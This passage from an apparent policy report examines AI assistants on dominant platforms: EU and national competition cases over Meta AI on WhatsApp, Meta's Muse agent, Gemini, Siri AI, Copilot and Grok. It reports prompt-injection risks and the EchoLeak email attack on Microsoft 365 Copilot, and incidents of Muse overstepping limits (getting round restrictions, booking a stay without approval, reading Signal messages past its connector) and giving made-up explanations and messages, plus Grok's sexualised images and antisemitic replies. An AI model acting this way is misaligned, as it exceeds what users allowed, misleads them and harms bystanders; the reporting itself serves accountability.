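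This is a prediction, and the evidence for it is mixed. ChatGPT did very well without being part of any messaging app, and most of its users reach it in other ways. The Commission's case is stronger for small assistants such as Luzia, which lack OpenAI's name and money. A chat window in an app people already open every day may be their cheapest way to find users.

### Meta's defence

A Meta spokesperson, quoted in Total Telecom's *Let third party AI assistants access WhatsApp, EU tells Meta*, denied that WhatsApp's business interface is a key channel for chatbots and said that people can get AI from app stores, operating systems, devices and websites. OpenAI says that 50 million people used ChatGPT on WhatsApp, which would make it at least a substantial channel, but we can't tell from that figure how many of them would have used ChatGPT without WhatsApp.

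Meta also argued that technical pressures justified the ban, but the Commission rejected this argument, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Assistants plausibly do put an unusual load on the system, since the interface was designed for customer service and a person may exchange far more messages with a chatbot than with an airline. But heavy traffic would better justify a message limit or a cost-based charge than a ban on every general-purpose assistant, including those with few users.

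Meta's complaint about price is stronger. In a statement carried by ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026), the company said the order lets OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free, at the expense of European businesses that pay for it. Schrepel found no earlier case in which the Commission had used this part of competition law to order free access. The Commission has not said what fee would be lawful, so Meta cannot tell how much it could charge later.

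The Commission can reply that Meta charged nothing for assistants' replies until October 2025, so the order only restores Meta's earlier terms. But companies often give a service away while few people use it and charge once it becomes popular. If Meta had introduced a small fee that covered its costs and also applied to the Meta AI department, the case against it would have been much weaker.

Meta's description of the beneficiaries is accurate but incomplete, because small companies can use the order as well as OpenAI and Microsoft. The complainants included the developer of the assistant Poke, the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish rival, according to GDN Online. Ribera said that half of the complainants were American, in response to suspicion that Europe was only protecting its own firms.

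### Italy and Brazil

The Italian competition authority was the first to act. It initially investigated whether building Meta AI into WhatsApp was itself an abuse of Meta's dominant position. When it announced the investigation in July 2025, it was concerned that Meta was imposing the assistant on users instead of winning them on merit. It also said users might come to depend on Meta AI, because its answers would become more useful as it learned about them.

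The concern is that people may start using an assistant because it is the default, then stay because switching would mean losing what it remembers about them. Someone who starts asking Meta AI for recipes because it is in the search box may later stay because it knows about their children's nut allergy. Under this theory, Meta would not need to block rival assistants to keep its users. The Italian authority raised this as a risk to investigate and has not established that it happens.

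After Meta changed its terms in October, the Italian competition authority widened its investigation to include the ban on rival assistants, and in December it imposed interim measures (escadas, *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*). The European Commission left Italy out of its objections in February because the national measures already applied there (European Commission, *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures*, 2026). Bloomberg (2026) reported that the Commission has since extended its investigation to Italy.

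Brazil followed in January 2026. Its competition authority, CADE, found preliminary evidence that Meta is dominant in instant messaging there. PPC Land's *EU accuses Meta of using fees to keep AI rivals off WhatsApp* reports that in Brazil WhatsApp has more than 150 million users and is on 99% of smartphones. Leaving WhatsApp to avoid Meta AI is therefore hardly realistic for Brazilians.

Both countries obtained exemptions from the ban, so their users could keep rival assistants that people elsewhere lost. They also moved faster than the Commission. Kirkwood attributes this partly to the lower legal threshold that national authorities in Europe must meet.

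### No authority has ruled on whether Meta AI is safe

All these proceedings are competition cases, in which the authorities asked whether Meta had treated rival companies unfairly. So far they have given only preliminary answers. None of them examined how often Meta AI gives dangerous medical advice, whether it favours Meta's interests, or how it treats a distressed teenager. The outcome will therefore not show how good the assistant is.

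The Commission's order also doesn't require Meta to remove Meta AI from the search box or let users switch it off, so it doesn't reduce the number of people the assistant can reach. It doesn't give rivals the same position either. Through the business interface, an assistant like Luzia is one more chat in the list, and users have to find it first.

Rival assistants on WhatsApp are not necessarily safer than Meta AI. WhatsApp does not consider a chat with a business end-to-end encrypted if the business stores its messages with Meta, as many businesses do. It also warns that a business can use what people tell it for its own marketing. A user who switches from Meta AI to a start-up's assistant on WhatsApp may therefore have to trust the start-up and still share the conversation with Meta.

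Even so, allowing rival assistants on WhatsApp could put some pressure on Meta to improve its own. Someone who dislikes Meta AI's answers could try another assistant without persuading friends to switch apps, though that doesn't help people who never notice that an answer is wrong.

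## Meta's Muse: an agent with access to private accounts

Meta AI comes with WhatsApp whether people want it or not, but it mostly answers questions. People have to sign up for Meta's newer agent, Muse, and can then let it read their email, fill in forms for them and spend their money.

Meta released Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026. By October 21, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). The Reuters investigation *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) reported that about a quarter of account holders return each day. That would be roughly 2.5 million people, less than a tenth of Xiaowei's daily users. *All it takes is a message on WhatsApp* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reported that Muse reached Italy on December 7, though the report comes from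 a small Irish website.

### What Muse does and when it asks

People give Muse a task by messaging it in its own app or in WhatsApp. The examples in Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) include booking travel, lowering a bill and selling a car for a higher price. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app.

Each user's Muse runs in Meta's cloud on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that has its own browser and stores the user's data and logins. Users who connect an email account choose whether Muse can only read messages or also send them. If they then ask Muse to claim a refund for a parcel that never came, it can find the order confirmation in their inbox, open the shop's website and write the complaint. A second agent, Sentinel, checks everything Muse tries to send out of the virtual machine. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorises the action,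 and Meta says Sentinel asks the user for permission when needed.

Meta says Muse needs the user's approval for actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. When Muse buys something, the payment service Link can create a single-use card number, which keeps the user's real card details hidden. Users can see what Muse has done and plans to do, and can disconnect an account at any time.

The approvals matter because an agent that reads email also reads whatever strangers write there. A scammer could send a message telling the agent to forward the user's bank statements, and the agent might obey. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Meta has published a rule for limiting the damage, the "Agents Rule of Two". Under this rule, an agent should have supervision, such as a person approving its actions, if in one session it reads untrustworthy material, uses private data, and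 changes things or sends information out. Muse can do all three, so Meta's own rule makes the approvals essential. But they only work if users read them, and someone who has approved forty harmless emails may well approve the next one without looking.

Some companies have stopped Muse from acting on their sites at all. Amazon won't let it shop there, and the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase has said the bank won't let agents into customers' accounts (Ma, 2026, *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'*). Meta had itself tried to keep rival assistants out of WhatsApp.

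### A friend who doesn't use Muse

In one of Meta's examples, Muse suggests a menu for a dinner party, remembers friends' dietary restrictions, and then sends the invitations. Those friends may never have signed up for Muse.

Suppose Tom emails his friend Priya that he has coeliac disease and can't eat gluten, and asks her not to tell the others yet. Priya has connected her email to Muse. While looking for something else, Muse reads Tom's message and stores the fact that he can't eat gluten on Priya's virtual machine, which runs on Meta's computers. A month later, Priya asks Muse to plan a dinner. It suggests a menu without bread and drafts the invitations. This is the help she wanted, but if the draft mentions Tom's illness, the others will find out unless Priya notices before she approves it.

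Tom can do very little about this. Priya can disconnect her email, tell Muse to forget what it has learned, or opt out of having Meta train its models on her conversations. Meta describes no such controls for Tom, who may not know that Priya uses Muse. He can ask her to use those controls, or tell her such things only in person. In Europe, data protection law would also let him ask Meta what it holds about him, but it is unclear how Meta would find a remark about him on someone else's virtual machine.

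Meta has promised a version of Muse, due in late 2026, that encrypts the whole virtual machine with a key only the user holds. This would help Tom, because Meta could no longer read about his illness. But only Priya would then be able to delete the information.

Fortune (2026) reported a similar debate about a ChatGPT feature that searches a user's Apple messages. Friends have always been able to repeat secrets. One critic accepted that sharing a screenshot breaks a friend's trust, but said it doesn't let a third party into the conversation. A security executive thought calling the feature spyware went a little too far, since it stays off until the user allows it. His point is fair to the user, but friends have no say in whether the feature searches their messages.

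The number of Muse users understates its exposure. One user's inbox can hold messages from hundreds of people, so Muse can read messages from many more people than have signed up.

### The dispute over messages on a Mac

In late September Jason Aten, a columnist for the American magazine *Inc.*, wrote that Muse had read private messages on his Mac although he had refused to connect Apple's Messages app. When he checked Muse's settings afterwards, the connection was on.

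Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, replied that Muse can read messages on a Mac only if the user has allowed both Full Disk Access and Muse's own Messages connector. Full Disk Access is a Mac setting that lets a program read files the system normally protects, including mail and messages. According to IT之家's *Meta否认AI智能体Muse未经许可读取用户私信* (2026), David Singleton, another Meta executive, said users can't choose any of the connector's options until Full Disk Access is on, that the Mac asks them to confirm that permission, and that Muse then restarts. In his view, even a bug in Muse couldn't get around these protections.

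Aten said Full Disk Access was off when Muse read his messages. Independent developers mostly doubted this. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) reported that the Mac blocked his own app when he added code to read the Messages database without the permission. He also tried reading it through another program that already had access, but this produced a warning that Aten would have noticed. A second developer, Jeff Johnson, tried to reproduce the events and concluded that Aten must have granted access at some point.

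In *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, Heer (2026) tentatively reads Aten's follow-up article to mean that Aten turned Full Disk Access on and then off again. If Muse could still read the messages after that, Heer writes, the Mac itself may have a security fault. Muse could also have copied the messages while it had access. Asking Muse didn't help, because according to Reece its first explanation was made up. Meta's technical case is stronger than Aten's, but it doesn't explain why the connector was on if he had declined it.

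Full Disk Access is also a crude permission. An app that needs only a user's mail also gets their messages and browsing history, and the user can't see what the app did with this data (Tsai, 2026, *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*). On October 2 Apple announced that it would require more explicit consent, and warned that such access can also compromise the privacy of the people users write to (statement reproduced in Gruber, 2026, *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*).

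Tests in November showed that Muse had other ways to read messages. A Meta employee had complained that Muse reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that competes with WhatsApp. She did not recall giving it access. Reuters worked with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit research group, to test whether Muse could read Signal messages. On an Android phone, Muse took the text from notifications. On a Mac, it used screenshots and Apple's accessibility tools for people with disabilities. In both cases it bypassed Meta's connector. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

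Signal's end-to-end encryption worked as designed in these tests, but Muse can read a message once the recipient's phone displays it. If Priya's Muse had these permissions, Tom would have been no safer telling her about his illness on Signal.

Meta replied that Android users have to opt in to notification access and that Mac users have to confirm the accessibility and screen-recording permissions. But one of its own employees had found the Android permission on by default. Even if Meta is right, someone who refuses a connector for their messages could reasonably believe that Muse can't read them. Stone's two permissions protect the database where a Mac stores messages, but they don't stop a program that can see the screen from reading messages displayed there. Nobody has shown that Muse read messages this way on Aten's Mac.

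### Faults in testing and after launch

Meta's employees were reporting problems with Muse right up to its release. In internal posts that Paul saw, one employee said the agent had got around its restrictions and exposed personal iCloud photos when asked to identify toys in pictures from a child's birthday party. Another had asked it to watch for tickets that sell out quickly, but it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes. Others were delighted, including one who called Muse "the third participant" on a honeymoon in Indonesia because it had been so useful in arranging the trip.

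Meta's vice president of AI products, Vishal Shah, told Reuters that the company had put off releasing Muse in April to make it more secure, and that it had since reached "the minimum bar". The delay is evidence that Meta was willing to postpone a product for safety, and similar evidence is missing for Tencent and Xiaowei. But the account comes from Meta, and employees were still reporting serious faults in launch week, which raises doubts about how high the bar was.

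More than two dozen later posts described unwanted behaviour after the launch. A man who had been chatting with Muse about fishing weather received two bank balances that were not his. He had never discussed banking with it and feared it was sending him someone else's information. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another employee said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. If so, the approval step either failed or was missing from that version.

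Meta called these isolated incidents and said it had already dealt with them. It said many of the suspected mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, or information Muse had made up. Reuters could not establish whether the bank balances were real. If they were, the barriers between users' virtual machines had failed; invented balances would be alarming but expose nobody. Meta also said its employees use different versions of Muse from the public, so we can't tell from their posts how often customers have such problems. Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what the agent does.

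### Advertising, training and steering

Meta has different rules for conversations with Muse and with Meta AI. In October 2025 it announced that, from December 16, it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see. Someone who chatted with Meta AI about hiking might see advertisements for boots. Users could adjust their advertising preferences, but the only way to opt out was not to use the assistant. Meta left out the EU, the UK and South Korea at first, and said it would not use conversations about sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics to target advertisements. On WhatsApp, the change affected only people who had linked their account to Meta's other apps.

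Meta says it doesn't share Muse conversations, or the data on a user's virtual machine, with its advertising systems. It also says there is no advertising inside Muse, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*. Outsiders can't check the first promise, and as worded it may not cover purchases Muse makes. Many online shops send Meta purchase records for advertising, and in its announcement Meta doesn't say what happens when Muse buys something from one of them.

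Meta can also train its models on conversations with either assistant, though Muse users can opt out. iGeeksBlog's *Meta AI gets a Mac app that can see your screen* mentions an Incognito Mode in Meta AI for chats that people want to keep separate. When Meta announced in April 2025 that it would train on Europeans' conversations with Meta AI, it gave them a form to object. People who message both assistants in WhatsApp therefore have to remember which rules apply to which chat.

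Meta has an obvious incentive to have Muse steer users toward its advertisers. They provide most of its revenue, and it expects to spend more than $130 billion in 2026 on AI chips and other infrastructure. Social Media Today reports that Muse connects to users' Facebook and Instagram profiles and can make purchases within Meta's apps. If someone asks Muse for a good hotel, Meta could gain by having it recommend one that advertises on Instagram. However, there is no documented case of Muse doing this, and Finke and Casper found no evidence that Meta's models favour the company. Meta also sells Muse subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, so it has a reason to keep users satisfied. Researchers could look for steering by giving Muse the same shopping requests many times and comparing how often it chooses Meta's advertisers and other sellers.

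The best evidence of a conflict so far concerns users' attention. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team told colleagues that the odd messages about money seemed to come from built-in prompts that Meta had designed to engage users between sessions. Muse apparently invented news because Meta had instructed it to start conversations. Some users want an agent that messages them first, for example when a flight changes, so the prompts weren't necessarily against their interests. But Meta also benefits when people open the app more often, and in these cases its attempt to bring them back produced false and frightening messages.

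### Reach without a forced default

People have to sign up for Muse, so its growth partly tests whether owning a dominant platform matters when the owner doesn't impose the assistant. Muse repeatedly topped the download charts after Meta promoted it heavily to the 3.6 billion people who use Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. A start-up could not have reached that audience for free. Meta can also offer Muse as a chat in WhatsApp, so users don't have to install anything.

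But Meta's reach may not be the main reason people signed up for Muse. Meta also advertised it in the New York subway, and people may have joined because a free agent that books trips and sells cars is attractive. Tencent's Yuanbao disappointed its owner despite heavy spending, so promotion by a large platform does not guarantee success. The number of people who joined Muse through links in Meta's own apps would be much better evidence of the effect of Meta's reach than total downloads.

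Leaving Muse is also fairly easy. A dissatisfied user can disconnect their accounts and delete the app without losing their WhatsApp contacts, although they would have to teach the next agent about their habits and plans. Priya could do this in an afternoon, but Tom would have to persuade her to leave, and then everyone else he writes to who uses an agent.

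## Assistants built into phones and PCs: Siri, Gemini and Copilot

In a Reuters test, Muse could read Signal messages on an Android phone and a Mac but not on an iPhone. What an app can read depends on the operating system, the software that controls every other program on a device. Apple makes the iPhone's operating system, Google makes Android, which runs on most other phones, and Microsoft makes Windows. All three also make an assistant, so each can give its own assistant abilities that it withholds from others.

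### What an operating system can grant

An ordinary phone app can use what the user types into it and anything else the user agrees to share, such as photos or a location, but it can't look inside other apps or operate them. This isolation protects users, because otherwise any free game could read their email. It also means that an assistant with no special permissions can answer questions but do little else.

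According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, 11 Android features let an assistant do more, and Google keeps many of the most important ones almost entirely for its own assistant, Gemini.

People can start a conversation with Gemini by saying "Hey Google" even when the screen is off, because a low-power chip always listens for the phrase. Google has not let other companies' assistants use that chip for their own wake words (Scott Morton, 2026, *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*). Holding down the home button also opens Google's tools, which can then see whatever is on the screen.

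Other features let the assistant know what the user is doing. Android keeps a central store of data from the user's apps, and only the phone's "default assistant" can search it. Users can make a rival the default, but only one app can be the default at a time, so a rival and Gemini can't both search the store.

Gemini can also act in other apps. An app's developers can give it ready-made functions such as "send a message", much as shops write skills for Xiaowei. Or Gemini can open the app in a hidden window and tap through it as a person would, which is how ByteDance's phone assistant operated WeChat. Long tasks need permission to keep running while the user does something else.

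Suppose Rosa installs a rival assistant with a model as good as Gemini's. Her sister texts to ask which flight she is on. Gemini can find the flight number in Rosa's email and suggest it before Rosa asks. The rival assistant isn't notified when the text arrives, so Rosa would have to open it and explain what she wants, which might take as much effort as looking up the flight herself.

Scott Morton doubts that a rival that can't act in other apps would attract anyone. That seems too strong for assistants that mainly answer questions. ChatGPT has lacked most of Gemini's privileges on Android, yet it was by far the most common main assistant in Zou's survey. Her argument is more convincing for agents, whose usefulness depends on what they can access.

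Access doesn't guarantee that an assistant will use it well. A review quoted in Daring Fireball's *The European Commission Ruled Months Ago That Google's Integration of Gemini* (2026) found Gemini "pretty bad" at operating apps when the feature first appeared on Samsung's Galaxy S26. A July 2026 Commission order gives Google until August 2027 to open most of the 11 features to rivals in the EU.

### Gemini replaces Google Assistant

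Android users who disliked Gemini used to have an easy alternative in the older, simpler Google Assistant. In August 2026, Google emailed users that it would start removing Assistant on September 4 and that they would not be able to switch back afterward (Sharma, 2026, *Google finally reveals exactly when your Android phone will lose Google Assistant*). By the end of September, the change had reached many phones. Simons (2026), in *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini*, found that the option to switch had disappeared from his Samsung, POCO and vivo phones.

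Google has sensible reasons for replacing Assistant with Gemini. Gemini can do more, and maintaining two assistants costs money. But some people had kept Assistant on purpose. A program that only sets timers and makes calls is limited but predictable, whereas a language model may misunderstand a request in new ways or make up an answer.

TechRadar's *'This will be my last Pixel'* collected complaints from Android users, and its title quotes someone threatening to give up Google's own brand of phone. Google went ahead despite the complaints. Users can switch brands to avoid an assistant, but replacing a phone is expensive.

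Android's settings have long let users choose another company's app as the default assistant, or none at all. Someone who chooses a rival to Gemini loses the features that Google reserves for it, and Gemini still appears inside Google's other apps, such as Messages.

About 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android phone. Removing Google Assistant makes Gemini the assistant on more of these phones, but many of their owners may never speak to it. Gemini runs on Google's own models, with small ones on the phone and larger ones on Google's servers.

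### Siri AI

Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, a new version of its assistant, on June 8, and Apple released the operating systems designed for it on September 14. The old Siri mostly handled short commands. Siri AI can hold a conversation, search the user's messages, emails and photos, and answer questions about what is on the screen. If a friend texts about a shared dinner, for example, the user can discuss with Siri what to bring and then save a recipe to the Notes app.

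Siri AI can also draft text in Apple's mail and messaging apps, imitating how the user normally writes to each person. A draft to a manager may consist of short bullet points, for example, if that is the user's habit. This saves effort but makes it harder for the manager to tell whether the user or Siri AI wrote the email. If the user sends a draft containing a mistake, the manager won't be able to tell from its style that anything is wrong.

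iPhone users can start Siri AI by voice, with the side button or by swiping down from the top of the screen. In the separate Siri app they can switch to ChatGPT, as Mendes (2026), in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*, shows. Siri is the default there. The switch is useful for someone who prefers ChatGPT's answers, but it doesn't necessarily give ChatGPT the same access to messages and apps.

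Apple did not say in its announcement whether Siri AI would be on by default. The company described it as a beta (unfinished) version for people with a supported device set to English. *Gemini-Powered Siri* (Pritchard, 2026) says that users can switch Siri AI off.

Siri AI reaches far fewer people than the iPhone. On iPhones, it needs a 15 Pro or later model, and Apple did not offer it in China while dealing with regulators there. In the EU, it was still available only on Macs in early December, according to trend.at's *KI-Siri* (2026).

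### How two rivals share one model

Apple and Google compete for phone buyers, but Apple's assistant depends on Google's AI. In January 2026 the two companies announced that Apple's next models would be based on Gemini. Apple then developed five models with Google. Two run on the user's device and three on servers, according to Apple's research site. The most capable server model handles the hardest requests and runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres.

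The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over* puts the price Apple pays Google at roughly $1 billion a year, citing press reports. In search, by contrast, Scott Morton notes that Google has spent tens of billions of dollars a year on deals with Apple and others that made its search engine the default.

Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, has played down the connection with Google. Miller (2026), in *Craig Federighi details Apple's collaboration with Google for Siri AI*, quotes him saying that Apple uses "none of the models that Google deploys to their customers". This is compatible with the January announcement, because two companies can build different models from the same underlying technology.

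The process seems to have worked roughly like this:

1. Apple's five models began from what Apple calls "a common initial foundation".
2. Apple then trained them further for different jobs, such as understanding pictures or writing long answers. Saleem, in *Apple Rebuilds Siri AI With Models Distilled From Google's Gemini*, reports that the models were "distilled" from Gemini, which means that they learned by imitating a larger model's output.
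3. Apple connected the finished models to its own software, which decides what information each request needs and which apps to use.

Apple says that its servers, and the ones it uses at Google, don't store people's requests or let anyone, including Apple, read them, and it lets outside experts check this. If the system works as Apple describes, Google supplies the technology behind Siri AI without learning what people ask it.

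Siri AI shares a model with Gemini, but iPhone users probably have little reason to fear that it will favour Google, because Apple did the later training and controls the instructions and software around the model. Gemini's factual errors and blind spots are more likely to carry over, so someone who switches from Android to an iPhone because Gemini gave bad medical advice could get the same advice from Siri. Apple's further training may have removed many such errors. Researchers could check by asking both assistants the same questions and counting the mistakes they share.

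Apple has published more about the models' quality than about their safety. Its graders preferred the main server model to its 2025 predecessor on 64.7% of text prompts and the older model on 8.7%. On safety, Apple reports "significant progress" and describes its methods, which include having native speakers of different languages try to provoke harmful answers, but it gives no comparable figures.

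### Apple's case against equal access

Apple argues that giving every assistant the same access as Siri AI would be dangerous. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), the company blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act for keeping Siri AI off European iPhones and iPads. It said regulators wanted any assistant to be able to read and send messages, make purchases and control other apps, without the protections needed to keep users safe. It pointed out that security researchers had already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos.

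Apple proposed an intermediary called the Trusted System Agent that would let rivals use the same features as Siri AI. It wanted to launch Siri AI in Europe first, then phase in the intermediary over 18 months. The Commission refused. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said nothing in the law prevented Apple from launching Siri AI, and that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption (ABC News, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, 2026).

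Apple and the Commission seem to be describing the same plan. Apple saw the 18 months as time to connect rivals safely, while the Commission saw them as a head start for Siri just when people would be choosing an assistant.

Apple is right that each assistant with deep access gives attackers another program to trick. A dishonest developer could also persuade people to grant access and then misuse it. But attackers could hijack Siri AI too, since it reads emails and messages from strangers. Apple's argument supports strict security checks for every assistant, including its own, better than it supports reserving deep access for Siri AI.

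The dispute could also be evidence that Apple will delay a product for safety, though a company that wanted to protect Siri from competition might have delayed it too. Apple has gone without an important feature on European iPhones for months, and Scott Morton expects it to be reluctant to wait much longer. On December 8 Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, said the company still wanted to offer Siri AI to everyone, in a way that preserves privacy and security.

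### Copilot in Windows and Office

Windows gives ordinary programs much more freedom than a phone does. A program installed on a PC can usually open the user's documents and capture the screen, so a rival assistant depends less on Microsoft for access than it would on Apple or Google. Microsoft's advantage comes more from where it can put Copilot, and from Office. Many companies keep their email, documents and meetings in Microsoft's services, and the business version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, can search all of these for an employee.

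Besides letting users uninstall the Copilot app, Microsoft has removed a Copilot search box from the Windows taskbar to "incorporate feedback", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft disables Windows 11's new "Ask Copilot" Taskbar feature*. *7 Ways Microsoft Is Finally Fixing Windows 11 In 2026* (Pathak, 2026) describes a wider backlash against AI and clutter in Windows.

Microsoft has also made Copilot more powerful. In autumn 2026 it introduced a desktop app that combines several versions of the assistant and includes Copilot Cowork, a feature that can take actions for the user automatically. A tutorial on the Windows 11 Forum, *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork to Automatically Take Actions in Copilot app*, shows how to turn this off for one account or for everyone who uses the PC. So Copilot may be easier to avoid than it was, but it can do more damage if it misinterprets a user's request.

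Microsoft also relies on other companies' models. It built Copilot mainly on OpenAI's models, and in September 2025 it began offering Anthropic's Claude in parts of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Someone who switches from Copilot to ChatGPT may therefore still be using an OpenAI model.

Few of the people in Zou's survey who had used Copilot relied on it as their main assistant. Use at work is harder to measure. In January 2026 Microsoft reported 15 million paid subscriptions to Microsoft 365 Copilot, equal to about 3% of the more than 450 million business subscriptions to Microsoft 365 itself. The figure is nearly a year old, and it counts subscriptions that employers bought, whether or not anyone uses them. Still, it suggests that most office workers did not have the version with the deepest access to their company's files.

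### Recall, and whether complaints work

In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes a picture of the screen every few seconds so that people can search for anything they have seen. Someone who remembers a blue sofa but not the shop could type "blue sofa" and find the page. Recall would also store private messages, bank balances and anything else that appeared on the screen. Microsoft planned to turn it on by default on a new range of PCs.

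Security researchers got hold of Recall before its release. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft employee, found that it kept the text from its screenshots in an ordinary database, which a malicious program on the PC could copy. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a tool that copied the database. Britain's privacy regulator asked Microsoft for an explanation.

Microsoft gave way within weeks. On June 7 it said that Recall would be off by default and that users would have to verify their identity before searching it. On June 13, five days before the planned release, it postponed the feature. It then moved the data into an encrypted area and let users remove Recall completely. Most owners of the new PCs could not get Recall until April 2025, about ten months late.

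This is good evidence that voice can work on a dominant platform. Few people can easily give up Windows, yet Microsoft accepted a long delay and changed the default. But the critics had advantages that most users lack. They could demonstrate the flaw, and hardly anyone had bought the new PCs yet, so customers could still refuse them. A US government review had also severely criticised Microsoft's security in April, and the company's president, Brad Smith, was answering questions about that in Congress on the day of the postponement.

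Those who wanted to keep Google Assistant had no such help. They complained that its replacement was worse, which is harder to prove than that anyone can copy a database. Recall's flaw also earned Microsoft nothing, so fixing it took only time and effort. It is uncertain whether the same critics could have forced Microsoft to give up something profitable.

Even after the redesign, Recall could store messages from people who had never used it, as Muse can. In May 2025 Signal blocked Recall from capturing the app's window, using a Windows feature meant to stop people copying films. This protected people who write to Recall users on Signal, but they had to depend on the app's makers to do it.

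### EchoLeak

In June 2025 the Israeli security company Aim Security revealed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which it called EchoLeak. The flaw allowed prompt injection, the kind of attack that also threatens Muse. An attacker could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing hidden instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot might read the email while looking for an answer, follow the instructions and send confidential information to the attacker. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

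The flaw was in a service that Microsoft runs for all its customers, so in principle it exposed every organisation that used Microsoft 365 Copilot. Training staff to avoid suspicious links would not have been enough to protect a company. But Microsoft could repair the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. Microsoft said no customers were affected.

EchoLeak therefore supports both sides of the argument about bundling, although Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw fully after Aim Security reported it in January. During that time, customers were using an assistant with a serious flaw they didn't know about. They were lucky that the people who found it reported it instead of exploiting it.

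The episode also weakens Apple's case for trusting only the platform owner's assistant with deep access. Microsoft made both Copilot and the software around it and had a large security staff, but it still missed the flaw.

### The Australian case over Copilot's price

Microsoft also added Copilot to its home subscriptions for Word, Excel and other programs, and raised the price. In Australia, the annual price of a Personal plan rose 45%, from A$109 to A$159, and that of a Family plan rose from A$139 to A$179. Microsoft told existing subscribers by email that they could pay the new price or cancel.

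In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft, alleging that it had misled roughly 2.7 million customers. According to the ACCC, Microsoft still offered a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, but subscribers could find it only by starting to cancel. Someone who needed Word for work would have had little reason to do that.

Microsoft apologised in November 2025, said it could have been clearer, and offered refunds to subscribers who moved to the Classic plan. The case concerns what Microsoft told customers about price, so it can't settle whether Copilot is safe or whether Microsoft may bundle it. But if the ACCC's account is right, the number of Australians who kept paying is very weak evidence of how many wanted an assistant.

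## Grok on X: a failure that reached people who had not used the assistant

Muse can read messages from people who never signed up for it, but the harm to them is so far mostly a risk. Harm to bystanders from Grok, the assistant on the social network X, is well documented. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, X users asked Grok to undress people in photos or put them in sexual poses, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. People could be targeted this way even if they had never used Grok.

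Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owns X. X has hundreds of millions of users but is not a near-monopoly. People who dislike it can post on Threads, Bluesky or Instagram, and few people need it to reach their family or make everyday payments. The case therefore provides little evidence about users who cannot easily leave a platform, but it shows what can happen when a company builds an assistant into a social network.

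### How people use Grok on X

Grok has an account on X. If someone types "@grok" and a request in a public thread, the account replies there, where anyone reading the thread can see the answer. The reply can then spread through X like any other post.

Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. About 95% were replies, and nearly all of those were written by someone other than the original poster. Often this is harmless, as when a reader asks Grok whether a politician's claim is true. But at least a quarter of the posts asked for an image. If Lena posts a holiday photo, a stranger can ask Grok to alter it, and the altered version appears under her own post, where her friends and colleagues may see it.

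### The antisemitic replies of July 2025

Grok's public behaviour had already changed suddenly on July 8, 2025, when its X account praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks in replies to users. xAI disabled the account's replies that day and apologised on July 12. It said an update to the software around the language model had restored old instructions, and that the model itself had not changed. The instructions told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about giving offence, which led it to write extremist replies in threads with extremist posts.

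According to xAI, the instructions were active for about 16 hours. The explanation comes only from the company, but it fits how suddenly the replies changed. A company can alter a chatbot's instructions for all its users at once, whether or not the chatbot is part of a platform. On X, however, people who had not asked Grok anything also saw the replies.

### How many images, and of whom

*AI-generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit where Bouchaud did his research, reports that requests to undress people increased throughout December. They surged after December 31, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between then and January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous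 nine days.

Conger and colleagues estimated that at least 41% of these images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked some of the results by hand.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated a higher total of about three million sexualised images. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made between December 29 and January 8. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images in the sample counted as sexualised. The estimate includes men and children, and it counts people in underwear or swimwear. Both teams classified finished pictures, so neither could tell whether the person shown had agreed. 1.8 million is the safer minimum.

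The Center's sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which it estimated a total of about 23,000. Because the sample included so few, sampling error alone could put the true number between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, calls all 23,000 child sexual abuse material, but the Center's category is broader than the legal definition, so some may not meet it. In a separate sample of 20,000 images, mostly from before the surge, Bouchaud found 30 of young women and girls in minimal clothing, some of them very young.

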